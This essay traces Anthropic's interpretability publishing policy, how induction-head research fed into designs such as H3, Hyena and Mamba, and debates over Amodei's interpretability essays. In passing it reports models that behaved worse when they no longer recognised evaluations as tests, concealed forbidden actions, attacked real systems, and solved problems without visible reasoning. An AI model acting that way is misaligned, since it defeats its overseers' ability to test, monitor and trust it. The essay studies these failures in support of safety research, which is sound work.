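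Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, used it for safety research, and began deploying it only after the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Several commenters under Anthropic's post gave it credit for this restraint. One guessed, with about 30% confidence, that OpenAI had developed ChatGPT in substantial part because someone there had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude. That is speculation, but an unreleased model can speed up a race in this way.

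The critic of the even spread preferred that Anthropic stop building larger models until it had worked out how abilities emerged between OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4. A commenter who returned to the thread in 2026 called the plan "a sad missed opportunity". Earlier jumps in ability had included skills as easy to describe as multiplying three-digit numbers, but the next jump would probably be too fuzzy to study that way.

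### The question about keeping interpretability private

A LessWrong reader raised an issue the post had left out, asking whether Anthropic, which seemed to hold back only capabilities research, should be more cautious about what it published. Much of Claude's usefulness came from RLHF and related methods, so holding Claude back in 2022 looked like caution about alignment capabilities as well. The reader thought more interpretability research might need to stay private too, since Hyena's creators had just credited such research as an inspiration for their new model design.

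Olah answered that it wouldn't be responsible to discuss in detail what Anthropic regards as safe to publish, but he described how the company decides. "We don't consider any research area to be blanket safe to publish," he wrote under Anthropic's post. The company weighs each release's expected safety benefit against its risk of accelerating capabilities. Difficult cases go to a formal review for infohazards, meaning information that can do harm by spreading.

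Olah's answer fills part of the gap in Core Views, because he was asked about interpretability and didn't exempt it from the weighing of risk. The answer is also stricter than his position in 2019, since Anthropic no longer waited for signs of acceleration before weighing the risk. Olah didn't say that the risk had ever outweighed the benefit for an interpretability result, or that Anthropic had withheld one.

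The procedure governs only publication, so it doesn't limit Anthropic's own use of a finding. Judging releases one at a time could also miss findings that are harmless alone but useful to a model designer when combined.

### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can read what Anthropic publishes and look for its ideas in other developers' models, but they can't see what it has withheld, who conducts the formal review or how the reviewers estimate benefit and risk. They therefore can't tell from a published paper whether the review was careful.

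The interpretability team shares a lot. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates Sept 2024* (2024), the team asks readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments that a colleague shares at a lab meeting. Some are minor points that it is unlikely ever to write up as papers. This suggests that the review rarely gets in the way of routine findings, though a team that shares unpolished work can still be strict about risk.

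A long list of unpublished findings wouldn't prove that Anthropic was being careful about capabilities either, because it could have withheld them for commercial reasons. *On closed-door AI safety research* lists such reasons. For example, a company may want corporate customers to see it as the only safe developer, or it may not want rivals to copy a method that also makes models more useful.

A company can keep findings secret while publishing its rules for doing so. Conjecture, another AI company, released its *Internal Infohazard Policy* partly "to encourage accountability". Anthropic's Zac Hatfield-Dodds defended a more closed approach in a discussion of Stein-Perlman's *Asks for Anthropic* (2024), a list of requests that includes greater transparency. Hatfield-Dodds argued that "confidential-by-default is the only viable policy", citing the unilateralist's curse and the way one disclosed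 fact can help a reader work out others.

Those are good reasons to withhold a dangerous finding, but weaker reasons to withhold how many findings the company has held back or who decides. A critic in the discussion complained of repeatedly hearing that Anthropic's conduct would look better to someone who knew what was happening inside the company. The critic acknowledged that this might be true but could not check. Another thought Anthropic should assign staff to find internal information it could safely publish.

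An independent reviewer could check some of this without making the findings public. METR, a group that evaluates the risks of AI models, examined a different Anthropic safety claim in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). It saw a draft of an internal review, got answers to more than two dozen questions, and tried to indicate where its conclusions relied on non-public evidence. With similar access to publication decisions, a reviewer could report how often Anthropic had withheld interpretability results and whether the reasons were convincing.

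### What Anthropic has changed since

Anthropic doesn't appear to have revised Core Views. In July 2026 the post on Anthropic's website still had its original date, March 8, 2023, and no note of any changes. Passages that LessWrong readers had quoted from the original were unchanged. The interpretability team's recent shift towards nearer-term safety work didn't require a revision, because Anthropic had said in the post that it would change direction if other work looked more promising.

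Anthropic had also promised "externally legible commitments" to develop models beyond a certain level of capability only if they could meet safety standards. It published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, according to its Transparency Hub. These commitments cover the dangers of models but not how the company judges the dangers of publishing research. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, noted that Anthropic can change the policy at any time and concluded that its central principle is trust.

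A newer document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets out safety goals, and its public version is redacted. Anthropic says it made the redactions partly to protect "sensitive IP", and that all full-time employees, the board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust can read the full text. People inside the company can therefore notice if the public version is misleading, though this gives outsiders little help in judging it.

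Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the infohazard procedure or announced a change to it, so Olah's short comment from 2023 is still the main public guide. Outsiders might not learn of a change, because they usually can't see decisions to publish or withhold a paper. Even with product launches, which everyone can see, Stein-Perlman was asking Anthropic in 2024 to confirm whether it had dropped an older policy against meaningfully advancing the frontier with a public launch.

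## 2022 to 2024: interpretability findings in new model designs, and the dispute over publishing

The Hyena model design, which prompted the March 2023 question to Olah about secrecy, drew on Anthropic's research into induction heads. Core Views on AI Safety describes induction heads as the mechanism behind much of in-context learning. They are still the best-documented example of an interpretability finding influencing new model designs.

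### How an induction head works

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most models move information between tokens with attention. For every token, each attention head computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. The head compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens so far, and copies in the values of the tokens whose keys match best.

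Suppose a model has read "Dr", "Varga", "smiled", ".", "Dr" and has to predict the next token. Two heads in different layers produce the answer:

1. In an earlier layer, one head copies information about each token into the token after it. The position of "Varga" now also records that "Dr" came just before.
2. In a later layer, the induction head computes a query from the second "Dr" that matches positions where "Dr" came just before. The best match is "Varga".
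3. The induction head copies "Varga" forward, which raises its probability as the next token.

The same steps work for any pair of tokens, even random ones. They take two layers because the second step uses what the first recorded.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads might account for most in-context learning. They measured this learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Early in training, the difference jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats, a logarithmic unit of prediction error, and then stayed level. A gap of 0.4 nats means that the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position (e^0.4 ≈ 1.5). Induction heads formed during the same short period. One-layer models formed no induction heads and learned little in context.

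The two changes could still have had a common cause, so the researchers altered the design. They "smeared" the keys by mixing each token's key with the key of the token before it:

new key of token j = s × (key of token j) + (1 − s) × (key of token j − 1)

Each head learns its own s, a number between zero and one. "Varga" then carries information about "Dr" without needing an earlier layer. With this change, one-layer models learned in context, and deeper models learned to do so earlier in training. When the researchers removed the induction heads from small models made only of attention layers, almost all in-context learning disappeared. They didn't do this with their largest models, where the evidence is correlational. They called their overall case "preliminary and indirect".

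Olsson and colleagues gave safety reasons for the work. Abilities that appear suddenly in training are hard to anticipate, and in-context learning makes it harder to predict what a model will do after reading a long text. But the smeared key is also a small design change that helps a model learn a valuable skill sooner, and anyone could read how to make the change.

### H3 turns the finding into a test

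Attention becomes expensive on long texts because it compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the work. A state space model instead carries forward a summary of fixed size:

x_i = A x_(i−1) + B u_i

y_i = C x_i + D u_i

Here u_i is the current input, x_i the summary, y_i the output, and A, B, C and D are sets of numbers learned in training. The amount of computation grows almost in proportion to the length of the text. In 2022 these models predicted language worse than transformers did. This might have been because of their design, or because transformers had received more money and ran on better-suited hardware.

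Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, looked for the cause with two small tests inspired by Olsson and colleagues. In the induction test, a model reads 30 tokens, and when a special marker appears for the second time, it has to produce the token that followed the first marker. In associative recall, it reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then "a", and has to answer "2". Two existing state space models did badly. Fu and colleagues concluded that these models lacked the ability to remember a token that follows a particular event and to compare tokens across a text.

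They designed a layer called H3 to supply both:

output = Q × SSM₂(SSM₁(K) × V)

Q, K and V are computed from the input, as in attention, and SSM₁ and SSM₂ are state space models. In the recall example, SSM₁ keeps track of the previous token. When "2" appears just after "a", the first multiplication passes it to SSM₂, which stores it. When "a" appears again at the end, the second multiplication outputs the stored "2". This is close to what the two attention heads do in a transformer.

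| Design | Induction test | Associative recall | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | not reported |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 | not applicable |

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. The tests used two-layer models, and the perplexity figures come from models with about 125 million parameters. On its own, H3 closed most of the gap with the transformer.

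Gated State Spaces fails the induction test, but the last column shows that with two attention layers it comes within 0.2 of H3, presumably because those layers supply the ability it lacks. Little of the gain in the version that beat the transformer therefore seems to depend on the part of H3 that came from studying induction heads.

Fu and colleagues trained such hybrids with up to 2.7 billion parameters. The largest reached a perplexity of 5.4 on a standard text dataset, compared with 5.7 for a transformer of the same size. A 1.3-billion-parameter hybrid generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a comparable transformer. That speed comes from the fixed-size summary, which state space models had before anyone applied interpretability to them.

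### Hyena and a wider set of tests

*Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023), by a team that overlapped with H3's, introduced a design meant to do without attention entirely. Hyena alternates long convolutions (here, weighted sums over all the preceding text) with multiplications by numbers computed from the input. Poli and colleagues described their tests as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability". They kept associative recall, added tasks such as counting and arithmetic, and made the sequences much longer. On sequences of 131,000 tokens, a two-layer Hyena model answered 97.2% of recall questions correctly and an H3 model 0.6%.

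The tests ranked designs in the same order as training on ordinary text did, a more useful result for engineers. A laboratory can therefore screen many designs with tiny models before paying for a large one. A commenter on Olah's views had described this faster search in 2019.

Poli and colleagues report that Hyena matched a transformer of about 350 million parameters with 20% less training computation. Their detailed figures show a saving of about 18%, with a perplexity of 9.2 against the transformer's 9.1. For a smaller pair of models, the saving was under 1%. Hyena's replacement for attention ran twice as fast as highly optimized attention on 8,000 tokens and 100 times as fast on 64,000, but it had no speed advantage on much shorter texts. They tested no language model above a billion parameters, so the paper couldn't show whether Hyena would perform as well at the sizes companies sell.

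### What became of these designs

The best-known successor is Mamba. Gu and Dao (2023) used the induction test and a copying task to identify another fault in earlier state space models. Those models applied the same fixed rule to every token, so they couldn't keep the important tokens and discard the rest. In Mamba, the numbers that control the summary depend on the current token. Mamba solved the induction test on sequences of over a million tokens. A Mamba model with about three billion parameters matched transformers twice its size, and Mamba generated text five times as fast as transformers of similar size. Dao had also worked on H3 and Hyena, and Mamba's basic block is a simplified version of H3's.

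*Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey of the field, describes H3 as the first model to close most of the gap between state space layers and attention. The tests have stayed in use longer than H3, and *Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models* (2026) uses recall and selective copying to analyze models that mix Mamba and transformer layers. Companies have released such models, including AI21's Jamba and IBM's Granite 4.0. The developers of the strongest closed models don't publish their designs, so outsiders can't tell whether those models use any of this work.

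Interpretability deserves some of the credit for this line of work, but probably not most of it. Olsson and colleagues gave designers a reason to think that a toy skill mattered for real language, so they knew what to fix. But Fu and colleagues trace associative recall to a 2016 paper, from before Anthropic existed, and H3's layout to an older method called linear attention. Much of the speed came from algorithms written to suit graphics chips. Someone would probably soon have noticed that state space models were bad at recall, so the induction-heads paper may only have brought that discovery forward by months.

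### A more direct descendant

The link to interpretability is tighter in a change that researchers at Baichuan, a Chinese AI company, made to the transformer itself. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, started from the two-step mechanism and asked whether one layer could do the work of two. Their answer was to mix each token's key with the previous token's key, and to do the same with the values:

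new key = α₁ × (own key) + α₂ × (previous token's key)

new value = β₁ × (own value) + β₂ × (previous token's value)

The first line is nearly the same as the smeared key from Anthropic's 2022 experiment, except that α₁ and α₂ don't have to add up to one. The change adds only four learned numbers per head. Xu and colleagues proved that a single layer with this change can perform induction exactly, and in a small experiment one such layer learned induction much faster than two ordinary layers.

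Xu and colleagues then trained full language models. The average score on eight benchmarks rose from 36.5 to 38.6 with 2.9 billion parameters and from 38.1 to 38.8 with 19 billion. The two gains aren't comparable, because the larger model had also trained on less than half as much text, so the smaller gain doesn't show that the benefit fades with scale. They ran most experiments only once, on private data, but in five repeated runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the modified version always had the lower training error.

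This is clearer evidence of spillover than H3, because an interpretability finding suggested a specific change, and the change improved models of a commercially relevant size. Baichuan's researchers say they designed the comparison model's architecture for production use, but this doesn't establish that the modified version went into a product. They also say that few others had used the analysis of induction heads to modify transformers. Anthropic had published that analysis two and a half years earlier, and using it this way was the obvious next step.

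The new designs may also help interpretability researchers. Xu and colleagues suggest that induction heads would be easier to find in their models, though they didn't test this. Olah hoped for this kind of gain from deliberate design.

### SoLU: changing a design to make it readable

Anthropic itself changed a model's design in 2022, with the aim of making the model easier to understand. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the activation function, the rule that determines how strongly each neuron passes on what it has computed:

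SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Softmax turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to one, and the largest numbers get most of the total. Strong neurons therefore suppress weak ones, so (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A concept on one neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), passes through almost unchanged, while one spread evenly over four, (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its strength, so training should tend to give each concept its own neuron.

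Models that used SoLU alone performed like ordinary models 30–50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the loss by adding a LayerNorm, a step that rescales a layer's activity. The resulting models, which ranged from 10 million to 50 billion parameters, performed like ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size. Training slowed by less than 1%.

To test whether SoLU neurons were easier to interpret, the researchers spent a minute or two on each neuron, reading text that strongly activated it, without knowing which model it came from. In models of up to 40 layers, they found a plausible meaning for about 60% of SoLU neurons, compared with 35% of ordinary ones. In the largest model, the figures were 42% and 33%, or about 25 and 20 of the 60 neurons sampled from each version. Chance could easily produce that difference.

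The fix for performance may also have undone part of the benefit. Elhage and colleagues suspected that a model could represent concepts with weak activations, which LayerNorm would then amplify. They later added a note that they had become more pessimistic about their measure, because a neuron can seem to represent one concept when it is most active and still mix concepts at other times. Such a design also seems less necessary now, since Arora and colleagues found that ordinary neurons give about as sparse a description of a model's computation as autoencoder features do.

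SoLU shows that interpretability researchers can alter a design without making models more capable. But Elhage and colleagues explain why such changes are hard to turn into a safety benefit. Training the largest models cost millions of dollars, and companies were unlikely to pay millions more for a readable model that performed no better. Readable designs are therefore most likely to spread if they also improve performance, which would be spillover. One candidate is a layer of sparsely gated linear neurons, which predicts text better for the same computation and lets researchers read its circuits without training a separate tool. So far, the evidence that it is readable comes from a small case study.

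### The publishing dispute of 2023

H3 prompted people in AI safety to ask whether interpretability researchers should publish everything. In April 2023, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan argued that there was no general answer and that the decision should depend on how much a finding helps alignment compared with capabilities. They recommended publishing low-risk work widely and showing high-risk work first to a few trusted people and organizations. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Nate Soares expected the field to need privacy before it succeeded, and wanted a network of researchers committed to keeping their insights out of capabilities work.

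Neel Nanda, who co-authored the induction-heads and SoLU papers while at Anthropic, wanted interpretability to be a large and open field. He argued that it still didn't work well and would improve faster if academics joined. He thought a rule of doing no harm at all would paralyze people, especially newcomers, whose first projects were unlikely to advance capabilities. In his view, choosing what to research mattered more than deciding whether to publish, because work that is too harmful to release is usually not worth doing. He did worry about findings that directly help capabilities researchers, and gave induction heads as an example.

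That example shows why his rule is hard to apply. Anthropic's researchers had good scientific reasons to study induction heads, and nobody could easily have predicted that a test built on them would help to design Mamba. James Payor, another participant, thought Anthropic's work on transformer circuits was excellent and was glad to have read it, but still thought publishing it had probably been harmful. He expected designers to use the new understanding to build more complicated models that nobody understands.

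Participants also disagreed about what follows from far more people working on capabilities than on interpretability. One said that this favors publishing, because a new result adds more to a small field than to a big one. Another said that it favors secrecy, because many more readers will be looking for ways to improve models than for ways to interpret them. A third said that one more way to improve models may add little if many already exist, whereas a single workable method could transform alignment if it has none. On this reasoning, a finding can be more valuable to alignment even if more people use it for capabilities. But the finding has to provide a workable alignment method, and one critic of the field could name only one example so far, a steering technique.

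One participant, who gave only the first name Lucius, argued that the safety and capabilities benefits of interpretability can't be separated. Lucius thought alignment would require understanding language models well enough to write one as good as OpenAI's GPT-2 by hand, without training. Anyone who could do that would probably also see how to build much better models, since engineers had found current designs largely by guesswork. A similar comment compared the problem to nuclear physics, in which the same knowledge leads to both reactors and bombs.

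Others thought the track record was already enough to answer this. One commenter asked for a single major advance that interpretability had decisively influenced. The commenter also said that researchers could measure the two effects separately by applying a safety method to a model and checking whether its general abilities improved along with its safety. Someone offered Hyena as an example of such an advance. The proposed measurement would have missed that effect, because removing induction heads from a model, as in the 2022 experiments, doesn't improve its general abilities. The experiments helped capabilities later, through other people who had read about them.

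Two commenters also speculated about Anthropic, without evidence. One guessed that its interpretability team was under pressure to produce insights useful to the rest of the company, while the other expected the team to choose its own research. Anthropic's answer was the publication review that Olah had described a month earlier.

### Would six months be a fair price?

1a3orn, a commenter on Soares's post, argued for openness even if it sped up capabilities somewhat. 1a3orn thought interpretability would improve as cars and software libraries have, through thousands of users who complain, fix small faults and add features, and not through the one great insight that people who favor secrecy tend to imagine. A tool kept secret would have few users and stay bad. 1a3orn would therefore accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if, five years later, everyone could easily look inside their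 models, rather than gain those six months and have no such tools.

This argument is about whether the world ends up safer, and it doesn't rely on safety gaining relative to capabilities. It does at least include an estimate of the downside, which is six months less to prepare for dangerous AI. Whether the benefit is worth that loss depends partly on how much time there is. Six months is a tenth of the time left if dangerous AI is five years away, and a third if it is 18 months away.

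The argument also assumes that developers who use the tools will learn whether their models are safe, but in 1a3orn's example they look inside their models to improve them. If thousands of engineers use a debugging tool to raise scores, it will become very good at that. It might also become good at finding hidden goals, but only if enough users look for them, and ordinary users see no error to report when a model conceals its goals.

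The comparison is most convincing if secrecy would leave the world without tools. But Hobbhahn and Chan proposed restricting only the riskiest findings. Under their plan, most tools could still be public. The downside of publishing everything instead would be whatever time the few riskiest findings saved capabilities researchers.

### From little spillover so far to little later

Chan, commenting on H3, knew of no interpretability-inspired advance that had lasted as models grew. Many attempts to build extra structure into neural networks help small models but stop mattering in larger ones. He therefore thought H3 should change few minds, but he didn't conclude that everything was safe to publish. Few design changes of any kind last, so each case gives little information, and one that did last could have a very large effect.

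A clean record rules out a high rate of major advances per finding, but not a low rate that may still matter. Suppose researchers have published 100 important findings, none of which caused a major advance. If each finding had an independent 3% chance of causing one, a clean record would still occur about 5% of the time (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). The record is therefore barely compatible with a 3% rate, which would mean about nine major advances from the next 300 findings.

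The calculation also assumes that future findings will resemble past ones, while the whole point of the research is to make them better. Hobbhahn and Chan suspected that interpretability's usefulness for capabilities grows in proportion to its usefulness for alignment. If u is the depth of understanding, b the safety benefit per unit and h the harm per unit, then

net value = (b − h) × u

There may have been little spillover so far only because u is small, which would also explain why interpretability had done little for alignment by 2023. The small amount of spillover therefore doesn't show whether b is larger than h.

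The proportional picture may overstate how much interpretability advances capabilities. One researcher, defending interpretability more recently, compared it to managing a national economy by getting to know random citizens. A government would learn something that way, but it would learn more from studying interest rates and tariffs. Likewise, many useful advances in AI came from reasoning about training as a whole, such as how much text to use for a model of a given size. It is also hard to advance capabilities by accident when hundreds of well-funded people are already working on them.

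The induction-head cases suggest that engineers can use a finding to improve models while their understanding of it is still shallow. Saanum (2025) found that some induction heads also use the tokens before a match to identify the most informative earlier continuation, which the standard account leaves out. H3 and KV shifting attention worked without that detail. This is partly reassuring, because if shallow findings are enough to improve models, engineers have had years to exploit them, and the known results are modest. It is less reassuring about safety, since an auditor who relied on the standard account would have missed part of what those heads do.

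Rising costs could also change the pattern. A commenter on Soares's post reported an argument that trial and error becomes more expensive as models grow, so companies may turn to interpretability for ideas they once found by tinkering. They may also turn to it because AI can now do some of the slow work of examining a model's internals, as suggested by the 2026 experiment in which GPT-6 Astra edited another model's weights.

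Outside Anthropic, there is still little public evidence of spillover from interpretability into capabilities. The clearest recent cases are small design changes and theoretical work on hybrids, and Goodfire's plan to guide training by looking inside models mostly describes what the method could do. A company that used interpretability to improve its best model would have commercial reasons not to disclose it, so the public record is least informative about the companies where spillover would matter most.

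## April 2025: Dario Amodei's argument for speeding interpretability up

In April 2025, two years after the dispute over what interpretability researchers should publish, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the whole field to go faster. In "The Urgency of Interpretability", he argues that people need to understand AI models before the models become overwhelmingly powerful, and that at the current pace they may not do so in time.

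### The steps of the argument

Amodei begins with what he calls perhaps the most important lesson of a decade in AI. He argues that progress is "inexorable" because the forces behind it are too powerful to stop, but that people can still change the order in which they build things, what they use them for and how they release them. They therefore have some control over whether interpretability arrives before or after very powerful AI.

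He then traces many of AI's risks to the fact that nobody understands how the models work. Developers can't rule out that training has taught a model to deceive people or seek power, since a deceptive model could lie when questioned, much as a terrorist could if asked whether they were one. They find jailbreaks, the tricks that get around a model's safeguards, only by trying them. Not understanding the models also makes the danger hard to prove. Nobody had caught a model "red-handed" having deceitful thoughts, so some people found the theoretical case for worry compelling and others found it laughable. Amodei sympathizes with both groups and thinks interpretability is the most likely source of "smoking gun" evidence.

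These benefits require very different amounts of progress. One well-documented case of a model planning to deceive its developers could persuade a government, and researchers might find it with a partial map of the model. They would need a nearly complete map to block every jailbreak. Amodei wrote that researchers had found 30 million features in one model, and that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, which suggests they had mapped 3% at most.

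Amodei's long-term aim is an "MRI for AI", a scan with a high chance of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie and the flaws that make jailbreaks possible. Developers would scan a model to diagnose a problem, treat it and then scan again, as doctors do with patients. He would "bet strongly" on interpretability reaching this point within 5–10 years, though Anthropic also aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. But AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he considers it "basically unacceptable" for people to be totally ignorant of how such systems work.

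If AI progress matched those early dates, the scan would come at least two years late. The argument therefore also depends on an unfinished scan being useful. Amodei says that every advance makes people better at finding problems, and so makes a good outcome more likely.

Amodei makes three proposals. Researchers in companies, universities and nonprofits should do more interpretability work. Governments should require AI companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before a release, but shouldn't yet require interpretability scans, because nobody knows what such a law should require. And export controls should keep advanced chips from China, so that democracies have a lead in AI and can use part of it to get interpretability ready.

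### Where the forecast stands

Amodei forecast the MRI for some time between April 2030 and April 2035, so it is too early to judge his forecast as a whole. By December 2026, the part about AI progress looked roughly on schedule. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors.

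Amodei's forecasting record is mixed. In early 2025 he predicted that AI would be writing up to 90% of software code within six to nine months. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, found this largely true at Anthropic, while AI was writing about 20–40% of the code at most other businesses. Amodei had been better at predicting what AI could do than how widely people would use it. His mixed record matters little here because the race with interpretability depends mostly on what AI can do.

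The interpretability half is harder to judge. Anthropic's team now puts nearer-term safety work first, and Lindsey's reasons for the shift suggest that the MRI is more necessary, but not that it is any closer. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read that reasoning may miss more. Claude and other models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the team has spent much of its time investigating why. The team can still hope to build a full MRI one day, but this work leaves less time for it.

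### The cost Amodei leaves out

Amodei does not discuss capability spillover in the 2025 essay. He comes closest when he says his three proposals are good ideas in their own right, "with few meaningful downsides". He lists "copying and sequential pattern-matching" among his team's early discoveries at Anthropic, but does not mention that this work, on induction heads, helped other researchers design H3 and its successors.

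Amodei wants the MRI to show the "cognitive strengths and weaknesses of the model as a whole", and developers could also use its results to fix those weaknesses in the next model.

The premise that progress is inexorable doesn't make this harm small, because it concerns whether powerful AI arrives, not when. Interpretability findings that help engineers could still make it arrive sooner, and faster progress is harder to steer.

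In his case for export controls, Amodei writes that a lead of even one or two years could decide whether the interpretability MRI essentially works by the time AI becomes transformative. If a year matters that much, losing one because interpretability research sped up capabilities would do comparable damage. He also doubts that companies in democracies could slow down even to address risks, and compares the attempt to stopping a freight train with a toe. That makes losing time more harmful, because it would be hard to recover.

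A better argument for ignoring spillover is that rival engineers would soon find the same improvements anyway, so any one interpretability finding would bring powerful AI forward by very little. This may well be true, but it is a claim about the size of the effect and needs its own evidence, because the strength of the forces behind AI doesn't establish it.

### Working through the race

Suppose interpretability needs seven more years of work and powerful AI is three years away. If a research program speeds up interpretability by 10%, but its findings also speed up capabilities by 20%, interpretability will take 7 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 6.4 years and powerful AI 3 ÷ 1.2 = 2.5 years. The gap shrinks from 4 years to about 3.9, which looks like progress.

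But interpretability was going to be about 43% finished (3 ÷ 7) when powerful AI arrived, and now it will be only about 39% finished (2.5 ÷ 6.4). The people who have to decide whether to trust the new systems will have worse tools than if the program had never existed.

| Invented case | Interpretability finished after | Powerful AI after | Gap | Share finished when AI arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
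| No program | 7.0 years | 3.0 years | 4.0 years | 43% |
| Interpretability 10% faster, capabilities 20% faster | 6.4 years | 2.5 years | 3.9 years | 39% |
| Interpretability 20% faster, capabilities 10% faster | 5.8 years | 2.7 years | 3.1 years | 47% |
| No program, AI delayed by a year | 7.0 years | 4.0 years | 3.0 years | 57% |

The two measures disagree because interpretability has further to go, so a given percentage takes more months off its date. With interpretability 10% faster, the gap would keep shrinking until capabilities were about 27% faster. If I and C are the years that interpretability and powerful AI would need without the program, and i and c are the fractions by which it speeds them up, then

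share finished = (C ÷ I) × (1 + i) ÷ (1 + c)

The share rises only if i is larger than c, that is, if the research speeds up interpretability more than it speeds up capabilities.

The gap is the better measure if harm builds up steadily over the years that people use powerful AI without adequate checks. The share seems closer to Amodei's concern, since he wants the tools to be as good as possible when the "country of geniuses" appears. The share also matters more if powerful AI could quickly finish the research itself, because people would then need tools good enough to tell whether they could trust that AI.

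Even if the share rises, the research isn't necessarily net positive for safety. In the third row interpretability gains, but legislators and everyone else getting ready for powerful AI have about three months less to prepare. In the last row, a delay brings the share to 57%. Without the delay, interpretability would have to go a third faster, with no spillover, to reach the same share. Amodei's case for buying time is therefore stronger than his case for more research, at least on these invented numbers.

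### What critics said

The most detailed criticism came from Neel Nanda, who had argued in 2023 for a large and open interpretability field. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025), Nanda rejected a belief he had once held, that interpretability offers a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. The belief rests on the idea that a clever, deceptive AI can say whatever people want to hear but would struggle to fake its own thoughts. Nanda called this an "isolated demand for rigor" because its supporters see the deep flaws in behavioral tests but assume that interpretability has none as serious. Even the best interpretability tools have built-in errors when no model is trying to hide anything.

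Nanda suggested that high reliability might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and he didn't expect any current approach to achieve that against an AI far smarter than people. He still wanted interpretability to be one of several imperfect checks that make different mistakes. For example, if behavioral tests miss 20% of deceptive models, an interpretability tool misses 50%, and their errors are unrelated, only 10% get past both. Adding the tool halves the number missed, but catching 90% is still far short of 99.9%.

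Nanda wrote the post to refute a stronger claim, that interpretability is the *only* reliable path. He later added a correction saying that Amodei hadn't explicitly gone that far. Amodei had indeed noted that interpretability wasn't his only tool for reducing risk. Nanda's disagreement with the forecast of a "sophisticated and reliable" scan still stands.

Nanda thought that reading a model's written reasoning was probably an easier way to make early powerful systems safer. That approach looks weaker after the 2026 findings about models that solve problems without writing their reasoning down. Those findings increase the need for interpretability, but they don't make it more reliable.

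The researcher Sayash Kapoor said in VentureBeat's *The interpretable AI playbook* that interpretability is "not a silver bullet", and that many of the most effective safety techniques, such as filtering a model's answers, don't require looking inside the model. He also warned against the "fallacy of inscrutability", the idea that people can't responsibly use or regulate a system they don't fully understand. People judge most technologies by whether they work reliably in real conditions. This is a good reply to the claim that opacity is unacceptable in itself, but it is less convincing about deception, because a model that behaves well only while people are checking would also look reliable. A more sympathetic response, *Beyond Interpretability*, accepted that interpretability is essential but suggested it may not be sufficient.

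Other readers objected to the essay's opening premise that nobody can stop AI. One complained that Amodei had stated it without argument and that the belief suited a company building AI. Another thought this uncharitable, since many people have argued for the premise at length and Amodei might sincerely believe it. But his sincerity wouldn't make the premise true, and the 2025 essay gives little support for it beyond AI's enormous economic value and competition with China.

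A few readers came close to raising the problem of spillover into capabilities. One had doubted that interpretability would ever compete with ordinary capabilities research, but thought Amodei's plan to gain a commercial advantage from it might be a reason to reconsider. Another accused him of welcoming a short-term capabilities advantage while presenting it as safety, as if the two never conflicted in a race. Amodei doesn't appear to have replied to either.

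### January 2026: one defense among four

Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, gave interpretability a more modest place, as the second of four defenses against AI that acts against people's wishes. The first is training, including the "constitution", a document of values that Anthropic trains Claude to follow. The third is monitoring models in use and publishing the problems found, and the fourth is coordination through industry standards and law. Amodei wants safety "in several different, independent ways", which is close to Nanda's set of imperfect checks.

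Amodei also explains what interpretability could add to testing. Developers can't test a model in every situation it will face, but if they knew how it worked, they could in principle deduce what it would do. He compares this to opening a watch that is ticking normally and finding a worn part that will fail next month.

Amodei has better evidence than he had in April 2025 that ordinary tests can mislead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized some of Anthropic's pre-release evaluations as tests. When the interpretability team altered a test model's internal state so that it no longer treated the situation as a test, it behaved worse. That experiment would have been hard to run by only observing the model's behavior, so it supports interpretability research even without a complete scan of a model.

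In a footnote, Amodei describes the hypothesis that Claude's basic mechanisms began as ways of simulating characters, since a language model first learns to predict text, including what the characters in a novel will say next. If so, researchers should be able to find something like psychological traits inside Claude. An auditor could then look for a manageable number of traits and would have less need to identify a billion separate concepts. Anthropic's researchers were still working on ways to test the hypothesis.

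Amodei no longer gives a date for the MRI. He still doesn't mention capability spillover, though he concedes that "the science of steering models can have some commercial benefits". He also describes using interpretability and training together in a "back-and-forth process", which is in some tension with his 2025 advice to keep interpretability as an independent check.

The omission is more serious because Amodei said in another passage that AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code and that models might be only one or two years from building their successors on their own. H3 appeared within about a year of Anthropic's analysis of induction heads, and Baichuan's change to the transformer about two and a half years after it. AI systems that do research could read a new finding and test it much sooner, so results that were harmless to publish in 2022 might not be now.

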